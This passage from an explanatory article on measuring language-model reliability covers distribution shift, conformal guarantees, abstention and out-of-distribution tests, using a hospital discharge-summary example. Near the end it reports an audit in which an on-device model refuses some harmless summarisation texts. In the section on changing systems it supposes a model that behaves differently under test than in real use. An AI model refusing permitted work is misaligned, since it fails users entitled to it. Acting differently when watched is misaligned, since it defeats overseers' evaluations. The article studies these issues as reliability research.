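The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind. It is 100% if every detail matters, because each record is then unique, but it may be close to zero if only the ward matters. The estimate also assumes that the test records and future patients come from the same source, so a hospital that left unusual patients out of the test would underestimate how many it had missed.

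Talwar measures coverage differently, using one sample to list the most common inputs and a separate sample to estimate how often new inputs fall outside that list. Talwar's basic method for estimating a failure rate then counts every input missing from an earlier sample as a failure. With 12% of patients missing, the hospital's estimate would be at least 12%. This assumption is safe but useless to a hospital that wants to show a rate below 0.3%. To justify an estimate below 12%, the hospital would need some reason to think that the software handles new kinds of patients about as well as familiar ones.

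### The same question in other words

A familiar question can count as a new input when reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword questions from four public tests. They discarded any version that failed either of two automatic checks for a change in meaning. Then they gave all the versions to 13 models, without random sampling during decoding.

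Average scores usually changed by less than 5 percentage points, but results on individual questions changed much more. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on SimpleQA with the original wording and 38.4% when the team used its most common result across all wordings of each question. The two sets of results differed on 14% of the questions, for example because the model answered one version correctly and abstained on the others, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The disagreement reached 23% for some small models.

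On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across the wordings. Memorising the original text would produce this pattern, but faulty rewordings could also contribute. People who checked about 1,250 of the pairs agreed that the meaning was the same in 92% to 98% of cases, so some of the rewordings probably changed the meaning.

Faghih and colleagues also had models reword each question before answering it. On part of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, which they count as an improvement. But for some models it also greatly increased wrong answers, which makes it a poor way to reduce confabulation. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it abstained much less.

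Changes to the instructions around a question can matter even more. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One of the tests, SST-2, asks a model to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy on it varied by only 3 points between the best and worst of four prompts, while the accuracy of Mistral-7B, which has more than twice as many parameters, varied by 50. Across the ten models, size did not reliably predict how much the prompt mattered.

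Karmakar and Chatterjee's most dramatic result came from a grading error. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, five models averaged 80% under ordinary prompts and 14% under a prompt that asked them to reason first. The scoring program read only the first character of each output, which under the reasoning prompt was often the first letter of a word such as "Let" or "The". When they searched the same outputs for the final answer, the average rose to 76%. A new kind of input can therefore cause errors in the grader as well as the model, and the score alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

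All of these models are small or fairly old, and Faghih and colleagues found that larger models were usually more consistent, so current systems may vary less. The hospital uses one fixed prompt, which removes one source of variation. But one doctor may write "ex-smoker" where another writes "quit 2015", so a test on a few doctors' notes may not hold for notes by the rest of the staff.

### Real users and changing systems

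The way people use a model can differ from the test even more than the wording does. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario, then named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

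The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The team read 30 conversation transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. Across all the conversations, the models' output included a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of cases. But only about a third of the suggested conditions were right, and users often failed to pick those out. Two people sent very similar messages describing a bleed around the brain, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in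 a dark room.

Other kinds of testing did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on medical exam questions about the conditions in each scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. The team also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and the two groups' results were only weakly related.

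The participants were not ill and worked from a written description, so real patients might do better or worse. The models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the study is strong evidence that testing a model alone can't replace testing it with its users.

The hospital's software doesn't chat with patients, but its test may have a similar gap. The graders used past records, which by then included late laboratory results and notes that doctors finished after the patient went home. In use, the software will write its draft on the day of discharge, when some of that information is missing. A fair test would use each record as it stood that day.

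The software may also change after the test. Zhao notes that a test result belongs to a particular configuration, which includes the model's weights, the prompt, the retrieval system and any filters. Zhao also cites Chen and colleagues, who found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT assessed only months apart. If the hospital's supplier replaces the model in March, the 1,000 clean drafts are evidence about software that the hospital no longer uses. If a model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in the two, even a test with the right patients and version could mislead.

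### When results do carry over

In practice, test scores often do carry over to new cases, at least for comparing systems. Talwar concedes that the theorem relies on a very adversarial model, one that is right on the test and wrong everywhere else. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce such a model.

The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new photographs to test models built for ImageNet, a large set of labelled images that researchers had used for years. The models were noticeably less accurate on the new photographs but ranked in largely the same order. Language models' scores on GSM8K also correlate with their scores on GSM1K, a newer set of similar problems.

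The rewording study gives more recent support. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, only two of the 13 models, both Llama models, swapped places when scores were averaged over the new wordings. On GSM8K, the top five models changed order, but their original scores were within one percentage point of each other. Faghih and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the original wording is still a sound basis for comparing models overall.

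A stable ranking would help a hospital choose between two suppliers. It wouldn't show how many bad summaries to expect, because all the models could do worse on new cases and still rank in the same order.

The hospital can get a useful failure rate for a different reason. Its task is narrow, since the software always does the same job with the same prompt, and the hospital can draw a random sample from a complete list of past discharges. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow may justify a statistical model of future inputs, even though open-ended conversation usually doesn't.

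Zhao suggests stating the population, unit, threshold and limits of such a claim. For the hospital, it might read: "For adult patients at this hospital, the upper 95% confidence bound on the chance that a draft contains a serious invention is 0.3%. This applies to the current version of the software and lapses if the model, the prompt or the record system changes." This is much narrower than a claim that the software is safe, but the hospital could defend it if the 1,000 records were a random sample and the graders missed nothing.

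Checking the mix of patients takes little work because nobody has to read any drafts. The hospital can compare the ages, wards and diagnoses in the test with those of all discharges. In the earlier example, this comparison would have shown that unusual patients made up 1% of the test but 10% of discharges.

The comparison covers only features that someone records. If the software fails on notes that contain a table pasted from another system, and nobody counts those notes, the two groups can match on every recorded feature and still have different failure rates. Drawing the test records at random from all discharges deals with this too, because the sample will have the same mix of every feature, recorded or not, apart from chance differences. But the sample represents only patients the hospital has already treated, and a new ward, a new record system or a bad flu season could change the mix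 next year.

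## Statistical guarantees from calibration data

Testing measures a system's failure rate but doesn't lower it. One way to lower it without changing the model is to withhold the outputs most likely to be wrong, which requires a cutoff for how much doubt is too much. *Conformal prediction*, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, sets this cutoff using a *calibration set*, a collection of cases with known answers. It limits the chance of an error on the next case without assuming anything about how the model works.

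### A threshold from 99 cases

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions, and its developer wants a short list of options that includes the correct one 90% of the time. The simplest method, *split conformal prediction*, has four steps:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Score each question by how badly the model did on it. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
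3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new question, score every option in the same way and list those at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the list contains every option that the model gives a probability of at least 30%. The list may have one option for an easy question and three for a hard one.

The list includes the correct option whenever that option's score is at or below the threshold. If the new question and the 99 calibration questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order, the new question's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the 90 lowest, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability. For n calibration cases and an error target α, the threshold is the score in position (n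 + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

Independent random draws from one source are always exchangeable. The argument holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are inaccurate, but the lists will be longer for a poor model.

The 90% is an average over both new questions and the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The true coverage for a given calibration set is the share of new questions whose list includes the correct option. With 99 independent cases and no ties, this coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets, and about 6% of sets give a coverage below 85%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 0.9 points.

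The error target also can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so with 1,000 cases the lowest possible target is about 0.1%. At that limit, the threshold is the highest calibration score. The chance that a new case exceeds it is about 0.1% averaged over calibration sets, but for a particular set the 95% upper bound is 0.3%, the same as the rule of three gave for the hospital's clean test. Conformal prediction therefore still needs large samples when errors have to be rare.

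### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) handles free text, which has no list of options to lengthen, by deleting details. A vague statement is true in more situations than a specific one, so deleting details makes the text more likely to be correct, just as adding options makes a list more likely to contain the right answer.

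In their version, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. It then writes five more answers to the same prompt, and each claim's score is the number of those answers that contain it. (Semantic entropy relies on the same kind of agreement.) For each answer in the calibration set, the method finds the lowest threshold at which removing all lower-scoring claims leaves only correct ones. A quantile of these thresholds, chosen as before, becomes the threshold for new answers. GPT-4 deletes the claims that score below it and merges the rest into a text.

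For example, suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the claim with a score of 3 is false. The threshold must be above 3 to remove it, and this also removes the true claim with a score of 1. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% error target, the method uses the 90th smallest of their thresholds. On average, at least 90% of new answers will then be free of false claims. This is much stricter than requiring 90% of the claims to be true, because an answer with even one false claim counts as an error.

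An empty answer contains no false claims, so a filter that deletes everything also satisfies the guarantee. The error rate therefore means little unless the share of text the filter keeps is also reported. Mohri and Hashimoto's results are approximate. They tested 50 prompts from each of three collections and labelled the claims themselves, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels in earlier research.

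| Task | Answers without false claims, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Questions from Google searches | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

These figures often overstate how useful the remaining text is. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 described four people with that name. The filter kept only the description of the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, so the answer would not help someone asking about the American football player.

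Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each collection at random into a calibration half and a test half. The average result was close to the target, but the results of individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each half had only 25 answers.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found that such filters deleted even more from medical answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo. With a 90% target and the same kind of score, the filter kept only 24% of the claims on average. Combining four scores, with weights chosen to keep as many claims as possible, raised this to 39%.

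They also tried lowering the target for each question until about 70% of the claims remained. For an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target required deleting nearly everything, while a 63% target kept almost the whole answer. Across questions, the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched how often the filtered answers were free of unsupported claims. Reporting these probabilities is more honest than putting a fixed 90% label on an almost empty text, but a patient who learns that a medical answer has a 63% chance of being free of errors still has to check it.

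"Free of errors" here also means only that GPT-3.5 Turbo itself graded each claim as agreeing with a reference answer, and a model had written many of those answers. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with this grader, whose errors the method can't correct. For biographies, the scores predicted truth so poorly that the team allowed up to three false claims to remain in each text.

Newer models probably make fewer false claims than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a filter would delete less of their text to meet the same target. But it will still delete some true claims unless its scores separate true claims from false ones perfectly.

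For the hospital, a 90% target is far too low, since it would allow up to 10,000 faulty summaries a year. The hospital's 1,000 clean drafts would not help it find a better threshold, because every draft was acceptable without deletions and a filter calibrated on them would delete nothing at any target. The hospital would first have to find many drafts with errors.

Deletion can also do harm, since a filter that removes the mention of a real penicillin allergy still satisfies the guarantee. Cherian and colleagues extended the method to failures other than false claims, but their theorem requires that deleting more text never makes the measured failure worse. Deleting more text can make omissions worse, so the hospital would have to control them in some other way.

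### Withholding whole answers

A simpler system either gives the whole answer or abstains. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, tested this with Google's Gemini Pro. The model gave one answer by greedy decoding and ten more at a temperature of 0.9, then judged how many of the ten matched the first. The system abstained if that number was below a threshold.

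They set the threshold as low as possible while keeping

(wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

on the n calibration questions. With 99 questions and a 10% target, the system may give at most nine wrong answers. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the new question is the one that goes wrong.

This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. A system that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets half of them wrong would meet a 10% target, even though its answers are unreliable. The table shows results for TriviaQA with 800 calibration questions. The "expected match count" is a finer version of the score that uses the model's probabilities for each possible number of matches. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

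| Target and score | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Abstentions | Wrong answers, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, match count | 0% | 100% | – |
| 10%, expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |
| 10%, token probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 14% |
| 20%, match count | 13.4% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 20%, expected match count | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16% |

In the first row, the guarantee holds because the model answers no questions. The match count is a whole number from 0 to 10, and even the answers that matched all ten samples must have included too many wrong ones to meet the 10% target.

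For the expected match count, the stricter target cut wrong answers from 14.2% to 7.1% of all questions, but the system seems to have achieved this mainly by answering fewer questions. About 20% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 16% under the looser target, although this difference may be due to chance because the test had only 200 questions.

Agreement between samples worked better than token probability on longer answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used 4,000 puzzles about when a person could have been at a certain place, 3,200 of them for calibration. With a 5% target, the model abstained on 40.5% of the puzzles using the match count and 61.4% using token probability.

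The method for grading these answers also had to be calibrated. The team checked 100 puzzle answers by hand and found that a standard measure of word overlap misjudged 45 of them. Asking the model to compare each answer with the reference reduced this to 4. Applying the conformal formula to those 4 mistakes gives (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 5%, so the true error rate may on average be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, a margin as large as the error target.

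### An average over all cases

All of these guarantees are averages. Suppose a method is right on 95% of cases in a group that makes up four fifths of the total, and on 70% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, or 90%. A 90% guarantee is therefore valid, but a person in the smaller group faces a 30% chance of error.

Cherian and colleagues found this pattern in biographies of more than 8,000 people, whom they grouped by how many views their Wikipedia pages received in a month. The error rate of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter varied with popularity, and the filtered text was less reliable for people the model had probably seen little about in training.

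Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each individual input, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that this is impossible to guarantee exactly without assumptions about the underlying distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) traces this result to Vovk and colleagues (2005), who showed that when inputs vary continuously, any method that is valid for every input and every distribution must give a trivial answer, such as a list of all the options. Somewhat weaker guarantees are still hard to achieve.

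For example, a new patient's exact record has almost certainly never occurred before, so the hospital has no calibration data on how the software performs on it. If the hospital doesn't assume that similar records lead to similar error rates, the software might be wrong on this record every time, and the only safe output is an empty summary.

A useful compromise is to require the guarantee to hold within groups. The simplest way is to calibrate each group separately, for example with one threshold for surgical patients and another for the rest. Cherian and colleagues use a more flexible method that estimates the threshold from features of the prompt, so the groups can overlap. In their biography experiment, the error rate stayed close to the target at every level of popularity because the method deleted more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

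If the hospital calibrates each group separately, each group needs its own labelled cases, and a lower error target requires more of them. A target of 0.3% requires at least 333 cases per group. The hospital's test contained only about ten unusual patients, which would allow a target of 9% at best. Using smaller groups also brings the hospital closer to the case covered by the impossibility result, a group of one patient.

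### When the model's settings change

The rank argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. A different mix of patients breaks exchangeability, but so can a technical change that leaves the patients and the trained model as they were. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, preprint, October 2026) measured the effect of two such changes: a change in temperature and *quantization*, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

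They tested eight models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four tasks in which the model chooses from a fixed set of answers. They used 12 combinations of settings, with three levels of precision and four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The table shows how often the list contained the right answer, averaged over the eight models, when the target was 90% and the models ran with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5.

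| Task | Calibrated with the same settings | With other settings, on average | With the worst other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, lists that should have left out the right answer on one question in ten left it out on about one in two with the worst settings. On the fourth task, choosing actions on a phone, the average loss was only a few points.

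The sotorasib example shows how temperature can do this. Suppose calibration at a temperature of 1 gives a threshold of 0.65, so the list includes every option with a probability of at least 35%. The right answer has a probability of 40%, so it is on the list. If the hospital then lowers the temperature to 0.5, the right answer's probability drops to 31% and it is no longer on the list, even though the question and the model's weights are the same.

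Each kind of change caused errors even when the other setting stayed fixed, and models deployed at a low temperature were the most vulnerable. But the size of the effect varied widely between models. When coverage was averaged over the four deployment temperatures, the worst result on DBpedia-14 with 4-bit weights was 22% for one model and 89% for another. Some changes raised coverage above the target, which includes unnecessary options but does no harm. A developer can't predict the effect from the size of the change and has to measure it.

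These are small models choosing among fixed answers, so the percentages don't apply to discharge summaries. The same problem could still affect claim deletion. At a lower temperature, repeated answers agree more often, so a false claim would get a higher score and might pass a threshold set at the old temperature. A supplier could change such settings to save money without renaming the model, and the hospital's guarantee would no longer hold, without anyone noticing.

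### Repairs and what they assume

The most reliable fix is to calibrate again with the exact settings in use. If the settings may vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for each combination and always using the highest of the resulting thresholds. This brought coverage back to the 90% target for nearly all models and tasks, but made the lists longer. The method assumes that the combination in use is one of those tested and that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases for that combination. Pooling the calibration cases from all 12 combinations worked much less well, with coverage of only 68.6% on MMLU-Pro, because a pooled threshold suits a stable mixture of settings and not each setting within it.

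If the patients change instead, the hospital can weight the calibration cases. In the earlier example, unusual patients made up 1% of the test records but 10% of all discharges, so each unusual record should count ten times and each routine one slightly less than once. This assumes that only the mix of patients has changed and that the software is still as likely to make an error on a given record. The hospital must also know the weights accurately, and the calibration cases must include every kind of patient it treats.

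Weighting can't add information about rare patients. If the ten unusual records among the 1,000 each count ten times, a new unusual patient also counts ten times and carries about 1% of the total weight. The score for that patient's draft is unknown, so the method has to use the worst possible score. If the error target is 0.3%, the 1% weight exceeds it, and the method would withhold everything for every unusual patient.

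Group-wise calibration doesn't need weights. If the error rate is at most 0.3% among routine patients and at most 0.3% among unusual patients, the overall rate is also at most 0.3%, whatever the mix. The hospital must define the groups in advance, recognise which group each new patient belongs to, and assume that patients within each group haven't changed. If the unusual patients come to include many people with a disease that none of the calibration records mention, separate thresholds won't help.

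Online updating makes the weakest assumptions about the inputs. After each error the system becomes more cautious, and after each correct output it becomes slightly less so. With a 10% target, the step after an error is nine times as large as the step after a correct output, so the steps balance when one output in ten is wrong. This keeps the long-run error rate near the target even if the inputs keep changing, but it gives little assurance about any particular case. The system could make many errors in one month and compensate by withholding almost all of its outputs in the next.

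Updating also requires someone to find out soon after each output whether it was right. A fraud detector may get this feedback when a customer disputes a payment. The hospital usually won't, because a family doctor may never notice an invented diagnosis. If the software counted every summary without a complaint as correct, unnoticed errors would make it less cautious.

### Training against calibration

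A developer could also train the model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) compares this training with selecting answers after the model has written them. The comparison used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and a score that penalizes errors, as in an open rubric. At a required confidence τ, a correct answer scores 1 − τ, an error scores −τ and an abstention scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct is above τ.

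The team trained the model by reinforcement learning in four ways, each with three random seeds. For comparison, they left the model unchanged and built two systems that decide whether to show its answers:

- The *calibrated filter* asks the model whether its own answer is true, then uses 500 labelled answers to convert the result into a probability of being right.
- The *learned selector* is a separately trained add-on to the model. It learned to recognise correct answers from 8,000 labelled examples, and the team calibrated it in the same way.

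The table shows averages for required confidences of 65% and 85%. The trained model is the version with the highest average score.

| System | TriviaQA: questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Average score | NQ-Open: questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the required confidence | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
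| Trained model | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors on those it answered. Most of the extra answers came at 85% confidence, where the filter answered only two of the 2,000 questions. The results at 65% confidence are a fairer comparison because both systems answered about 40% of the questions. The share of wrong answers was 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for the filter.

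The gain came from a better score, not just from more labels. When the team refit the filter's original score on the same 8,000 labels, the results hardly changed. Calibration can correct probabilities that are too high or too low, but it couldn't make the original score better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

All versions of the trained model abstained far more often than the original, but Terven and colleagues couldn't establish which changes to the training helped because the results varied too much between random seeds. Training was difficult partly because this method compares several responses to the same question. If all of them are answers, the penalty τ lowers every reward by the same amount and doesn't affect the comparison. The model then learns which answers are better but not whether to answer at all. A different training method might work better, so the study is weak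 evidence against learned abstention in general. Training the selector took about 2 hours in all, compared with 24 for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

On NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, every system scored below zero, which is worse than always abstaining. The selector still ranked answers more accurately than the filter, but its probabilities were based on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, 43% of its answers were wrong, even though it had to be at least 65% confident to answer.

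Some of this is due to the grading program, which accepted only exact matches with the reference answers. The team reviewed 62 responses that the program had marked wrong, using labels that ChatGPT proposed and one person checked, and judged 40 of the responses correct. The sample wasn't representative, so this doesn't give the program's overall error rate. With the corrected labels, the selector's advantage on TriviaQA barely changed, and its average score on NQ-Open rose only to −0.004.

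None of the systems in this study has a conformal guarantee. A developer could add one by setting a conformal threshold on the selector's scores, which would limit wrong answers as a share of all TriviaQA questions. The guarantee would not extend to NQ-Open, because questions from the two collections aren't exchangeable. Similarly, a hospital that bought a selector calibrated on another hospital's records would need labelled drafts of its own before relying on the threshold.

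## Out-of-distribution testing

Recalibration requires labelled cases from the new conditions, which a hospital can't have until the conditions have changed. It can look for problems earlier by running an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses inputs deliberately chosen to differ in a stated way from some reference data.

"Out-of-distribution" means little until someone specifies the reference distribution. Researchers would often like to use the model's training data, but developers of large commercial models publish little about theirs. *OODBench* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, compares its material with the training data of open models. It concludes at 95% confidence that at least 90% of such models have an overlap of 5% or less. For closed models, it has to rely on assumptions.

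Most testers avoid the problem by making one concrete change to a data set they already have. The hospital can't tell whether a record from another hospital would be new to the model, but it can tell that the record comes from a different place than its own 1,000 records. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions of a test and those of later use, and each out-of-distribution test imitates one.

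### Later dates, other sites, other languages

The simplest design takes the test data from a different source than the data used to adjust the prompt. A hospital could adjust its prompt on records from 2024 and test it on records from 2025, or adjust it on four wards and test it on a fifth. The patients, the forms and the doctors' writing habits then all change together, as they would in real use, so a lower score alone isn't enough to tell which change caused it. For exam questions, testing on later data has another advantage, because a model can't have memorised questions written after its training ended.

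*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 questions from a published exam guide and 50 new ones that were in no database. Each model answered every question in English and in Turkish. The team found no detectable difference between the published and new questions or between the two languages, but warned against treating this as evidence of clinical reliability.

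The warning is sensible, partly because 50 questions is a small sample. If a model gets about 90% right, the difference between its scores on two separate sets of 50 has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so one model could have gained several points from familiarity with the published questions without anyone noticing. The language comparison is more precise because it uses the same questions twice.

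### Changes with a predictable effect

Software engineers often have to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. In *metamorphic testing*, they run a program on an input, change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, run the program again and check whether the two outputs are related as expected. The earlier check on a model that multiplies by 7 worked this way.

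Some changes to a patient's record should not affect the model's summary. If the hospital lists the blood results in a different order, the summary should still list the same diagnoses. Other changes should have a specific effect. If a program removes every mention of warfarin, a blood thinner, from the record, warfarin should disappear from the summary too. If it still appears, the model has invented a prescription, and the hospital can detect this without a clinician reading either summary.

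Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question should not affect which one is right, but in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) it changed 59.1% of a medical model's answers. The model chose option A 45.9% of the time, although A was right only 32.2% of the time.

Stronger models now pass this test. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) shuffled the answer options of 300 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. In a smaller run on 100 questions, no model switched between right and wrong on more than four, so there were few individual changes that could cancel out in the average.

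Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, made larger changes. They wrote 240 clinical cases, each in a plain version and a harder one that added, for example, irrelevant detail, emotional language or a jumbled timeline. In one set of 40 cases, the patient's account contradicted the findings. A patient might deny drinking when blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol. GPT-5 abandoned nine (27%) of the judgements it had got right in the plain version, compared with 6% for DeepSeek. The small open model Qwen3-8B also abandoned 27%, and a version of it with extra training on medical texts abandoned 50%.

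These percentages come from about 30 cases per model, and the rule behind them is debatable. A patient's denial is weak evidence, but a doctor might still reasonably become less sure because of it. A metamorphic test can't be better than the tester's judgement about what should change.

The share of judgements that change can also mislead, since a model that labels every patient urgent never changes its answer. Shen and colleagues think something similar explains the steady results of a heavily compressed model, which did badly on their separate index of how well models extract information. That explanation fits poorly, because the model judged the urgency of 39 of 40 plain cases correctly and kept 38 of those 39 correct judgements in the harder version. The index also favours short answers, so wordiness could have lowered the model's score.

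A more serious gap is that the test doesn't catch persistent wrong answers. A model that invents the same drug whatever order the hospital lists the blood results in will pass every time.

### Removing the right answer

Many multiple-choice tests can't show whether a model would reject every option when none is right. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and kept the 68 for which this was now the right choice.

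All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three each fell by between 18 and 25 correct answers.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a question should do equally well on both versions, so the drop suggests that models match familiar patterns. This is plausible, but the drop could have other causes. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to reject every alternative, which can be harder than recognising one correct answer. That option is also rarely correct on exams, so a good student might hesitate too. The experiment does show that a high score on the original questions is a poor guide to what a model does when the expected answer is missing.

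Newer models still have the problem. Afrasyab made two versions of each question, one without the correct option and one without the description of the patient. Each version had an extra option saying either that no other answer was correct or that there was not enough information. Afrasyab told the models in the prompt that this option might be correct. The table shows how often they chose a medical answer anyway, on 300 questions from MedQA and 200 from MedMCQA, another exam collection.

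| Model | MedQA: answer removed | MedQA: description removed | MedMCQA: answer removed | MedMCQA: description removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.7% | 22.3% | 37.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.3% | 17.7% | 40.5% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.3% | 8.7% | 30.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.7% | 12.7% | 25.0% | 89.5% |

The high error rates in the last column reflect a flaw in the test, because MedMCQA questions are short and a model can often answer them from what remains. Some errors in the other columns may also be defensible, since a program altered these questions, whereas the clinician in the earlier study rejected 32 of 100. The hint in the prompt probably lowered the error rates. The two studies therefore can't show how much models improved between 2025 and 2026.

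The choice of questions mattered more than the randomness of the models. When Afrasyab ran the answer-removal test five times on a fixed set of 50 MedQA questions, Opus 4.8 failed on 26% to 28% of them in every run. It failed on 18% of the first 100 questions.

A model might choose "none of the above" because it is confused, not because it has ruled out the other options. *DialToM* (2026), a test about predicting how conversations will develop, checked for this with questions where one of the other options was correct. GPT-5 chose "none of the above" on at most 2% of them and Mistral Nemo on 4% to 11%, far less often than they chose it when it was right. The results were less reassuring in *RealFin* (2026), which leaves necessary conditions out of financial questions. Several models correctly chose "none of the above" on more than 85% of the English questions, but their explanations supported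 the choice in only 8% to 30% of cases.

### False premises and missing information

Free-text questions have no answer options to remove, so testers ask about things that don't exist or build a false assumption into the question. The right response is to abstain or to correct the assumption. For example, a tester could ask who sang lead on "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song. Testers have to keep the invented name private, because once it is on the web, as the invented name bixonimania was, a model may repeat a source instead of inventing an answer.

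Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, used 110 such questions in an August 2026 audit of the language model that Apple lets outside developers use in their apps. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. They counted a response as a confabulation if it gave a substantive answer with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. They also gave the model 310 harmless texts to summarise, such as emails and news, and compared it with three open models of similar size.

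| Model | Confabulated on false premises | Refused harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% | 0% |
| Ministral-3B | 7.3% | 0% |

With 110 questions, the 95% interval for Apple's model is 60.0% to 77.3%, so its lead over the others is too large to be luck. But the other models ran on a remote service, which may have affected the comparison.

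A model could score perfectly on questions with false premises by refusing everything, so an audit like this also needs ordinary questions. Apple's model refused only about 1 of 150 answerable questions. Its 57 refusals of harmless texts were a separate problem, which Apple's more permissive setting barely affected. Making the model more cautious overall would probably reduce confabulations but increase refusals.

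The model's stated confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On factual questions it averaged 98.8 out of 100 and was no higher when the model was right. Repeated sampling worked much better. Pandey and colleagues took five answers to each question and had the system abstain when the answers conflicted. On 76 of the false-premise questions, this cut confabulation from 75.0% to 2.6%, which suggests that most of the invented answers varied from sample to sample. But it also made the system abstain on most ordinary factual questions. The system answered 28.2% of them and got 82.8% of those answers right.

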